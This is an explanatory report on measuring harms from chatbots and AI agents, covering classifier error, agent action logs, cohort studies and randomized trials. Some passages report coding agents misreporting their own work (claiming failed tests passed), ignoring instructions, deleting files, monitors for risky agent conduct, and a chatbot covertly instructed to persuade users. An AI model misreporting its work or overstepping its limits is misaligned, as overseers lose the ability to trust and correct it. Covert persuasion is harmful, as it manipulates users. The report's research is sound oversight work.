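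The 0.076 percent represents about 1,140 conversations, and with a sample this large, sampling error alone would put the rate between roughly 0.072 and 0.080 percent. It is much less certain that the classifier labeled the conversations correctly.

In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screener kept almost 90 percent of those with any moderate or severe sign. The researchers compared it with the full classifier, not with human readers, so a case that both models overlooked would not count as missed. The screener also removed 78 percent of the rated conversations, compared with 93 percent of the random sample, so its recall could be different on the random sample. If it kept 88 percent of the severe cases there, correcting for the missed ones would raise the rate modestly, from 0.076 to about 0.086 percent.

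The severity ratings are a bigger problem. To check them, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that earlier classifiers had rated severe. The model gave the same rating as the person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent.

Agreement within one severity level is weak evidence that a rate of severe cases is accurate. If a person rates a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe, this measure counts the two as agreeing, but the model has added a false case to the severe total. Moderate cases are also much more common than severe ones, so if the model rates even a small share of them severe, these false cases can outnumber the real ones.

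Suppose the sample contained 6,000 conversations with moderate reality distortion potential and 600 with severe, and the model's ratings were never off by more than one level. If the model rated a tenth of the moderate conversations and 90 percent of the severe ones as severe, it would count 600 false cases and 540 real ones. The total would be 1,140, which is the number Sharma and colleagues found but nearly twice the true number.

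It is just as possible that the model rated many severe cases as moderate, in which case 0.076 percent is too low. The two agreement figures don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, because they combine errors in both directions and all seven scales. A table with the number of conversations at each pair of human and model ratings would be far more useful, and so would human ratings of a few hundred conversations that the model rated severe. Anthropic's privacy rules kept people from reading the random sample, but they could read conversations that users rated, since users share these with Anthropic when they give feedback. The result might not carry over to ordinary use.

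The researchers found one error through clustering. Their classifier for "authority projection" was meant to find users who treated Claude as a superior, for example by calling it "Master". It also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". Among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, this reversed relationship was the second most common pattern.

The researchers checked the classifiers for actualized harm on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more flags. A classifier that flags 0.048 percent of conversations can't be wrongly flagging more than that, so its specificity must be at least about 99.95 percent. But most of its roughly 720 flags could still be wrong. The examples the researchers read make it unlikely that all the flags were wrong, though a handful is too few to distinguish a precision of 50 percent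 from one of 90 percent.

Sharma and colleagues consider the actualized rates a probable lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. This is a good reason to think that many cases are missing, but the rates are a lower bound only if false alarms don't outnumber the missing cases.

The large differences between subjects are more convincing than the exact rates. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. To produce that gap by itself, the classifier would have to be many times more prone to false alarms on relationships. That is conceivable, since people often ask Claude for personal judgments there, but it would be a very large error. Sharma and colleagues describe their method as giving a broad picture,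 not precise estimates.

### When flags can show a trend

A classifier that gets the level wrong can still show a change, as long as its errors stay the same. The false alarms then add about the same amount to both periods and cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the result for two samples:

change in flagged rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × change in true rate

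With a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, the multiplier is 0.899, so the flagged rate changes by about nine tenths as much as the true rate. Percentage changes are more misleading. If the true rate doubles from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, the flagged rate rises by only 39 percent, from 0.163 to 0.226 percent. The earlier drop in specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent would produce a larger rise, 61 percent, with no change in the true rate.

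The sample must also be large enough. If a classifier flags about 1,140 conversations in each of two samples of 1.5 million, chance alone could easily make the counts differ by 8 percent. With samples of 100,000 and about 76 flags in each, chance could make them differ by about 32 percent.

When the definition of a harm changes, counts from before and after the change are no longer comparable. If a developer counts conversations in which the chatbot approves of someone stopping a prescribed medicine, and then decides to include supplements that a doctor recommended, the count will rise on the day of the change. A new classifier, a new threshold or a new version of the model that does the labelling can also shift the count, even if the written definition stays the same. Dobi and colleagues found that recall varied by more than ten percentage points between models given the same kind of task.

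A fixed classifier's error rates can still change as users and the chatbot change. If a game about a psychiatric hospital becomes popular, the classifier may wrongly flag its players' conversations for psychosis for a month. If users adopt new slang for self-harm, an old classifier will miss more conversations about it each year, and the flagged rate may fall while the true rate rises. A classifier tuned to one chatbot's gushing praise may also miss quieter flattery from its successor, leading the developer to record a false improvement.

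To guard against this, Dobi and colleagues keep the labelling model at a fixed version where they can, store the version of the prompt, policy and model with every result, and regularly send a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers. Before accepting a jump in the measured rate as real, they label the same items again and have specialists examine the ones that contributed most to the increase.

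When a developer replaces a classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations. If the old one flags 0.163 percent of March's sample and the new one flags 0.263 percent, the developer knows the difference comes from the classifier. The right adjustment to earlier figures depends on why the new version flags more. If it has the same recall and just adds 0.1 percentage points of false alarms, the right adjustment is to add 0.1 points to every earlier month. Multiplying the earlier figures by 1.6, the ratio of the two rates, would exaggerate every past rise and fall.

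Relabelling the old conversations with the new version of the classifier is better, and Dobi and colleagues do this periodically. But a developer that deletes conversations after a few months can relabel only the recent part of the series, so it has to run both versions side by side before it retires the old one.

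## Measuring what AI agents do from their action logs

A chat log is mostly text, so counting harms in it depends on how a person or model interprets the words. An agent's log also contains actions, and software can record many facts about them exactly, such as how long each command took.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed action logs from about 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, in one week of June 2026. Each session consists of turns, which begin with a user's request and end with the agent's final response. Within a turn, the agent alternates between calling a model and using tools. The median session had 3 turns and 13 tool calls. The logs showed that tools failed in 9 percent of turns and that the agent often retried many times afterwards. Because the logs contained no prompts, code or details of commands, they could not show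 whether the agent was, for example, repairing a website or damaging it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's optional traces record who or what approved each call, how long the call waited for permission, and how long it took to run. If a user approved forty commands in under a second each, they probably didn't read them.

### What software records and what a model adds

Developers often have a model read the log and add judgements to it. Published figures can mix the two kinds of information:

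| Subject | Recorded by software | Judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, time, duration, error | Purpose, risk, whether anyone could undo it |
| Oversight | Approvals and their source, interruptions | Whether a person seems to be involved |
| Result | Lines of code added or deleted | Whether the user got what they wanted |

The recorded fields can still mislead. For example, the command that deleted the engineer's backups would count as a success. Session length is also a poor measure of how long an agent works alone. The average Copilot session lasted 62.6 minutes, but in the median session with more than one turn, the agent spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for the user.

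A model's judgements have the same kinds of error as classifier flags, but researchers can sometimes check them against a recorded field. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model labelled the main purpose of each Claude Code session. The software had recorded code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. Researchers can't check a risk score this way because no software records risk.

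### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used both kinds of information. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and had Claude judge each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the earlier conversation. Anthropic reports that 80 percent of these calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

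When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, if an agent moderates an online forum, its log contains people's posts, and Claude may mistake the people who wrote them for supervisors. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate of human involvement, 73 percent, as an upper bound. But the API data doesn't cover what happens after a call leaves Anthropic's system. If a customer's employees review every email before it goes out, the true share with human oversight could be higher.

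The 0.8 percent isn't a rate of harm, because most emails to customers are irreversible but harmless. Some of the actions may also not have been real. For instance, Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were executed.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions. An average can also hide a dangerous call. If 99 calls in a group score 1 and one scores 10, the group averages 1.09. The results left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by one or two customers would not have appeared.

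The researchers could study whole sessions in Claude Code, but only for that one product. They measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly even when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks better models can't be the only cause. Users may have learned to trust Claude with longer tasks.

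The 99.9th percentile of turn duration has fallen somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February. An influx of new users with short turns can lower the percentile even if the original users don't change their behaviour. For example, if 1,000 of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all of them short, only one turn in 2,000 is that long and the percentile falls.

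People with more experience of Claude Code gave it more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, since a user who can reject a command before it runs has less need to interrupt.

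But the rise in interruptions could also come from longer turns. Suppose new users' turns average 5 actions and experienced users' turns average 12. Then 5 interruptions per 100 turns is 1 per 100 actions, and 9 per 100 turns is 0.75 per 100 actions, so experienced users would interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. The averages of 5 and 12 come from Anthropic's later study, which found them for people it rated as novices and experts at their task, so they may not fit people with few or many sessions.

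Counting interruptions is also a poor way to measure misbehaviour. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32 percent). In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help.

### Rates per call, per session and per deployment

The 0.8 percent figure is a rate per call. It is the right one for estimating the total number of irreversible actions: if agents made 10 million calls in a day at that rate, about 80,000 would be irreversible. But an engineer deciding whether to leave an agent unattended needs to know how many sessions contain at least one such action. If every call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the answer for a session of 100 calls would be:

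share of sessions with at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 = 0.55, or 55 percent

For a session with 13 calls, the median in Liu and colleagues' data, it would be about 10 percent.

The calls in a session aren't independent, because they serve the same task and use the same tools and permissions. An agent that sends invoices may perform an irreversible action in every session, while one that only reads code may never perform one. Failures can also cluster when an agent keeps retrying a command that fails.

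The percentage of calls that are irreversible doesn't determine the percentage of sessions that contain one. If 1,000 sessions contain 100 calls each, and 800 of all those calls are irreversible, the rate per call is 0.8 percent. The 800 calls could all come from eight sessions that only send emails, which is 0.8 percent of sessions, or from 800 different sessions, which is 80 percent. Anthropic can't tell which is closer to the truth for its API traffic because it can't join the calls into sessions.

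Sessions in the same code repository aren't independent of each other. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied breakdowns between developers and coding agents, such as an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. When one session had a breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the first session had none. An unsolved problem may carry over to the next session, or some projects may be harder for agents. Either way, 1,000 sessions sampled from ten projects give a researcher much less information than 1,000 independent sessions would.

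Sampling by call also gives long sessions more weight. When a session approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the agent condenses the earlier part. In Liu and colleagues' Copilot data, sessions long enough for this made up 7.8 percent of all sessions but 38.9 percent of tool calls, so they would make up about 39 percent of a random sample of calls.

Suppose a person supervises half of the calls in those long sessions and 90 percent of the calls in the others. The supervised share is about 74 percent if every call counts equally and about 87 percent if every session counts equally. The first figure describes the average action, and the second describes the average session. A researcher can convert the first into the second by dividing each call's weight by the number of calls in its session, but only with session identifiers.

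A deployment is an agent that a customer has set up for a purpose such as handling refunds. Rates per deployment can differ even more from rates per call. If five large deployments with safeguards make 80 percent of all calls, and 95 small deployments without safeguards make the rest, then only 5 percent of deployments have safeguards. A regulator therefore can't use Anthropic's 80 percent figure to work out how many agents operate without safeguards.

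### Expertise and success in Claude Code

Anthropic's expertise study, published in June 2026, analyzed about 400,000 whole sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but 20 percent of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

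The model also rated each user's expertise at the task. It counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching change saved to the project. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, while users with intermediate or higher ratings did so in 28 to 33 percent. The comparison is between sessions with similar work, estimated value, subject and month, and between users from the same broad occupational group.

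Success was rarer for everyone in sessions with clear evidence of trouble, where novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices also abandoned 19 percent of these sessions with nothing achieved and no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A safety estimate based mainly on professional programmers could therefore be too optimistic for people who are new to a task.

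Some of this gap may come from how the model rated expertise. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. If Claude misunderstands a simple request and the session goes badly, the user may look less expert than they are. The comparison can't remove this problem, because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent deploying, configuring, or otherwise operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent. Mistakes in deployment can immediately affect a live service, so harm could increase even if the error rate per session stayed constant.

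The study left out non-interactive use, such as agents run from a script, though Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. The autonomy study's Claude Code results also cover only interactive sessions. Researchers can therefore learn little from these data about agents that work with nobody present, whose mistakes could go unnoticed for longest.

### Independent collections and other developers

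Researchers outside the companies can study sessions that programmers have agreed to publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 such sessions, with 2 million tool calls, from developers who installed a logging tool. Unlike Copilot's logs, these records include the full exchanges between users and agents.

Baumann and colleagues repeated some of Anthropic's measurements on the Claude Code sessions in their collection. The longest turns were similar in length to those in Anthropic's study, with a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes, although the median was only about 20 seconds. Users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, far less often than in Anthropic's study, which found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted.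 The difference could come from the users, the period or how each team identified a question. This discrepancy makes Anthropic's finding a weak basis for assuming that agents generally ask when they are unsure.

Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had posted to public repositories. They had a model find cases where a developer corrected or objected to something the agent did. A second check by the model removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be real.

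In about 90 percent of the cases, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. In 11 cases, the model rated the damage to a system as hard to reverse. That is at most one session in about 1,900, but the model's severity ratings matched experts' ratings only 64 percent of the time, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. The study also leaves out problems that developers fixed silently or never noticed. For example, if an agent deletes a file that nobody needs until the following month, the session will contain no complaint about it.

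These 11 cases can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8 percent either. Tang and colleagues counted damage that was hard to reverse, while Anthropic counted irreversible actions of any kind, including sending an email the user wanted to send.

Comparisons of breakdown rates also depend on whether the unit is a turn or a session. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user turn when people worked with an agent inside a code editor, and 0.051 when they used one from the command line. But command-line sessions are often longer, with 59 turns at the 95th percentile compared with 25 for editor sessions. If the rates per turn stayed constant, sessions of those lengths would each contain about three breakdowns. The command-line breakdowns would probably be more serious, because those that damaged a system more often affected the wider project or something outside it.

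How researchers define a behaviour can affect its measured rate as much as the unit they count. Agents misreported their own work, such as by claiming that a failed test had passed, in 22.6 percent of Tang and colleagues' cases, or about 18 cases per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. Some of Tang and colleagues' sessions contain several cases, but the two collections overlap, and most of the tenfold gap probably comes from what each team counted. Neither figure could have come from tool logs alone, because someone has to compare the agent's account with what it did.

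OpenAI monitors its own employees' coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that tens of millions of agent runs over five months produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real cases at the highest severity level. OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how many cases the monitor misses.

A company's own staff are also unusual users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that the move from chatbots to agents was smallest among individual users, larger in organisations, and largest inside OpenAI. The alert rate among OpenAI's employees may therefore be a poor guide to the rate among its customers, who give agents different tasks and may supervise them less closely.

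### Outcomes that only the customer can record

A developer can see that its agent sent a command and that the command ran, but the consequences usually appear in the customer's systems. If an online shop's agent issues 2,000 refunds in a month, the developer's log will show 2,000 successful tool calls. The shop's accounts might show that 60 of those refunds went to people who weren't entitled to them, and that the shop recovered the money from 45. The developer would need the shop's accounts to calculate the error rate, 3 percent, and the rate of lasting loss, 0.75 percent.

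Many safety questions about agents depend on records of this kind:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did an employee check the agent's email before it went out? | The company's approval records |
| Did a trade really take place, and what did it lose? | Brokerage statements |
| Did the agent's code cause an outage or a security breach? | Deployment history and incident reports |
| Did the agent show a patient's file to someone with no right to see it? | The hospital's access rules and audit log |
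| Could anyone restore the files an agent deleted? | The backup system |

Customers can often connect an agent's log to their own records. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, sends its log to a system that the customer chooses. The log includes a session identifier, the time of each tool call and, by default, the details of the call. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds could match each refund in its accounts to the call that issued it, then read the request that led to it. It could also compare the agent's error rate with that of the employees who handled refunds before.

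SWE-chat shows how much researchers can learn by linking action logs to even one later record. Its logging tool connects each session to the code that developers saved, so Baumann and colleagues could calculate that about 59 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the saved version. Their automated security scan of the saved code found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written almost all of it, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Developers may use agents for different kinds of projects, so the agents may not have caused the whole difference. The scan also doesn't show whether anyone ran the code or exploited a flaw in it. Finding that out would again require records from whoever used the software.

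Large customers have enough sessions to do this research on their own. For example, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. Most companies are much smaller. If a firm checks the outcomes of 3,000 sessions and finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 sessions, by the rule of three. Measuring rarer harms would require many customers to combine their records.

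## Following users over time and testing what AI causes

A count of harms in chats or in an agent's actions describes one period. To learn whether a harm is growing among a system's users, researchers have to compare periods, and the result depends on whether they compare the same people.

### Snapshots, cohorts and panels

To take repeated snapshots, a developer draws a new random sample of all traffic each time, for example in one week of January and one week of June. In a cohort study, it picks a fixed group of accounts, such as everyone who signed up in January, and follows their records. A survey-linked panel also follows the same people over time, and adds questionnaires that can cover mood, sleep or friendships.

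Snapshots can show a rising average when no user has changed. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in January: 800 office workers, who seek comfort in 1 percent of their conversations, and 200 students, who seek it in 6 percent. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall share is 2 percent. By June, all 1,000 still use the chatbot exactly as before, but another 1,000 students have joined and also seek comfort in 6 percent of their conversations. The overall share is now 4 percent. A developer that followed the January cohort would have found a steady 2 percent.

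Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent. The arrival of new users could have explained this rise. Chatterji and colleagues split users by the quarter in which they first used ChatGPT. Later cohorts sent a higher share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each cohort. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, the non-work share stayed very close to the share among all users. They conclude that most of the change came from existing users rather than newcomers.

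A cohort's average can also mislead if it covers only the members who remain. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per weekly active user grew in every cohort. But suppose a cohort has 50 people who send 2 messages a day and 50 who send 10, an average of 6. If 40 of the light users quit, the average rises to about 8.7, even though nobody who stayed sends more messages. Anthropic's experience curves for Claude Code have the same weakness, since people who disliked the tool probably never reached 750 sessions.

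People leaving a cohort can't increase its total number of messages. The total for ChatGPT's earliest users fell somewhat during 2023, began growing again in late 2024, and was higher than ever by mid-2025, so some people in that cohort were sending more messages.

### Why an account is not always a person

Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of accounts to exceed the number of people. One person may sign up with two email addresses. OpenAI counts logged-out users by browser cookies, so someone who clears their cookies, or uses both a phone and a laptop, can count twice in a week. When a family shares one account, however, several people count as one.

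These errors matter more for trends than for totals. Suppose a man uses one account for work and opens another when he feels low, to keep those conversations separate. The developer sees one user who stays content and a new user who is distressed, and misses the change in the man's mood.

People also move between products. If the man's employer buys a business subscription, his work messages move there and his personal account becomes almost entirely non-work, even though he asks the same questions as before. Chatterji and colleagues studied only consumer plans, so moves like this could explain part of the rise in non-work use they found within cohorts. Technical help also fell from 12 to about 5 percent of messages in a year, and they suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and the API.

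### Linking usage to other records

Researchers can learn more about users by linking their accounts to existing records. Chatterji and colleagues linked about 130,000 ChatGPT accounts to publicly available data on the users' jobs and education. They found that people with more education, and people in highly paid professional jobs, were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

They did this in a data clean room, a protected computing environment in which two parties can combine their records without seeing each other's. A vendor obtained the employment data. Before the researchers could run an analysis, a committee of six of the paper's authors had to approve the request, and then the data partner had to approve the code. The clean room released results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, they could have appeared only within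 a broader group such as "medical professionals". The vendor deleted the data after the study.

The minimum group size limits the privacy risk of linking records but makes rare harms almost impossible to study. If all 130,000 users were active in a given week and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT as a whole, there would be about 91 such users. The clean room could not release even that total, let alone a breakdown by occupation. The sample also leaves out people with no public employment data, who probably include many young or unemployed people.

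### Consent, selection and dropout

Public records rarely show how people feel, so researchers have to ask them. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up that they could ignore. The pop-up appeared only on the website, but the voice mode that Phang and colleagues were studying was at first available only on phones. People who used voice only on their phones never saw the survey. Those who answered may have had stronger feelings about ChatGPT than those who closed the pop-up.

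Phang and colleagues believe a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and let them choose whether to join. But telling people enough to let them decide can change how they behave. Someone who knows that researchers are studying emotional dependence may hesitate to call a chatbot a friend.

People also leave panels, and those who leave may be the ones researchers most need to study. Suppose 1,000 members all rate their wellbeing at 6 out of 10 in January. By June, 200 have fallen to 3 and the rest haven't changed, so the true average is 5.4. If 150 of the 200 stop answering, the average among the remaining 850 is about 5.8, and the panel shows a fall of about 0.2 instead of 0.6. Researchers can check whether people with low January scores were more likely to leave, but the check would find nothing here because everyone had the same score in January.

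### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose the woman who stopped taking her antidepressant belongs to a panel. Between September and November, her already low mood worsens and her time with the chatbot triples. The chatbot may have harmed her, perhaps by taking up evenings she used to spend with friends. Or she may have felt worse and turned to it for company. Stopping the medicine may also have both lowered her mood and kept her awake at night with nothing to do but chat. In that case the chatbot might have contributed by approving of her decision, but the extra hours would have done no harm.

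Each explanation calls for a different response. A limit on daily use might help if her time with the chatbot is making her feel worse, but if she is using it because she already feels worse, the limit could remove something that helps her.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can rule out some explanations for a link between AI use and wellbeing. In September, Ana spends 20 minutes a day with a chatbot and rates her wellbeing at 8, while Ben spends 60 minutes and rates his at 4. A single survey would link heavy use to poor wellbeing. By November, Ana has doubled her use and Ben has halved his, but their ratings haven't changed. If hundreds of people followed this pattern, the link in September would probably reflect lasting differences between people, such as chronic pain. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of anything that stays constant. But two months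 may be too short to detect a harm that develops slowly.

Repeated answers also show the order of events. If someone's mood fell in September and their use did not rise until October, the extra use can't have caused the September fall. But a monthly questionnaire can't show which of two events in the same month came first, and even a known order can mislead. A man who expects a divorce may start confiding in a chatbot weeks before his mood collapses, which could make the chatbot look like the cause.

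Repeated measurement can't rule out a third factor that changes during the study, such as a user losing a job or stopping a medication. Researchers can ask only about the factors they think of.

### The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT with several methods, so their results show what each kind of data can contribute. Phang and colleagues describe the whole project. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomized trial in detail.

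| Part | People | Period | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform analysis | About 6,000 heavy users of voice mode | Three months, starting in late 2024 | Classifier labels for emotional cues in each conversation |
| Linked survey | 4,076 respondents, of whom about 400 also had usable classifier labels | Mid-November 2024 | 11 questions, answered once |
| Randomized trial | 981 people who finished, out of 2,539 who enrolled | 28 days | Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use |

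Each day, OpenAI identified the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages, added any new ones to the group for its platform analysis, and followed them from then on. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given emotional cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a few people showed a clear rise.

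The way people were selected could explain some of the falling lines. People joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so their use would tend to drop afterwards even if nothing else had changed, an effect called regression to the mean. If people also show more emotional cues on heavy days, those cues would tend to drop too. The records also begin after someone has become a heavy user, so they don't cover the weeks in which the habit formed.

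In the linked survey, people who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support. This is evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise. But each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the friendship or the emotional conversations came first.

### What the trial found

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, through a neutral voice or through a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each participant to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. This produced nine groups, and an average of 109 people per group finished the study. Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let the researchers analyse their conversations, in return for $100.

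Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished with worse scores on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. This result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but participants decided how long to continue after the first five minutes. People who socialised less at the start did go on to use ChatGPT slightly more, which is some evidence that struggling people use it more, but the correlation was very weak, at -0.09.

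The comparison between text and voice is stronger, but it holds daily use equal even though the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. With that adjustment, people in both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group. The engaging voice group scored about 0.11 lower on the five-point dependence scale. Daily use was 4.35 minutes by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, so someone who talked for six minutes was unusually keen for the text group but ordinary for the engaging voice group. Holding time equal therefore compares different kinds of people and loses part of the benefit of random assignment. Comparing whole groups without adjusting for time would better show the effect of giving people a voice instead of text.

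Dropout adds more doubt, because only 39 percent of those who enrolled are in the results. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned type of chatbot. The groups ended up similar in size, with at least 99 people in each, so similar numbers probably left each group, but different kinds of people may have left. If the engaging voice irritated unhappy people into quitting, for example, the rest of that group would look healthier.

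### Where the platform data and the trial disagree

OpenAI also compared voice and text in a separate sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations. Most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This difference doesn't show that voice makes people more emotional, because users chose which one to use. In the trial, where participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, ChatGPT's messages contained more emotional cues in the text group than in either voice group, and participants also disclosed more about themselves by text.

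Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice, which fits both results. The difference reversed once people could no longer choose, so a causal conclusion from usage data can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

However, the trial doesn't establish how voice mode affects people who seek it out. Nearly 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and many discussed topics the researchers had set. A lonely person who chooses a voice and talks to it every night might respond differently.

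### Random assignment and eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Random assignment is the strongest design for finding causes because the groups differ at the start only by chance, even in ways nobody has measured. If one group later does worse by more than chance would explain, researchers can rule out both that its members were already struggling and that an outside event affected only them. A trial can still misrepresent ordinary life if it makes people do things they wouldn't otherwise do.

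*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But nearly everyone in such experiments discusses the topic the researchers chose, and few people might ever raise it in ordinary use.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid people to use it as they would any other. The study was about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue briefly against the user's view of basic income whenever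 the topic fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used the chatbot without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

In a ballot on basic income, eight weeks of hidden persuasion would move support by an estimated 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation would move it by 21. On a more sensitive scale made from three questions, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations). A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.

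The 95 percent range for the 1-point estimate runs from -1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data fit both no effect and a shift large enough to decide a close election. The three-question scale gives slightly better evidence that the effect was above zero.

### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

Many people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered any persuasion. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of them. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics about money, which raised that share to 60 percent by the end.

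The main result counts everyone assigned to the group, including people who never saw an argument. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat estimate. It is the right one for predicting what would happen if a company gave such an instruction to its chatbot. To estimate the effect on people who did encounter the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided by the increase in the share of people who had at least one such conversation, 51 percentage points:

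effect on those reached ≈ 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the hidden instruction affected people's views only through those conversations. The result is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so low exposure can't be the whole explanation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

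Timing probably also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, while the hidden arguments could be weeks old. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but only 0.10 remained three weeks later. They had planned another survey on basic income four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the hidden effect was small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

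Dropout was much less worrying in this trial than in the ChatGPT trial. About 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between groups. But selection into the trial was severe. The researchers sent 4.97 million invitations, about 1,570 for every person who took part, and participants were more often Democrats and more politically engaged than voters in general. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but the effects could be different in people who ignored the invitation.

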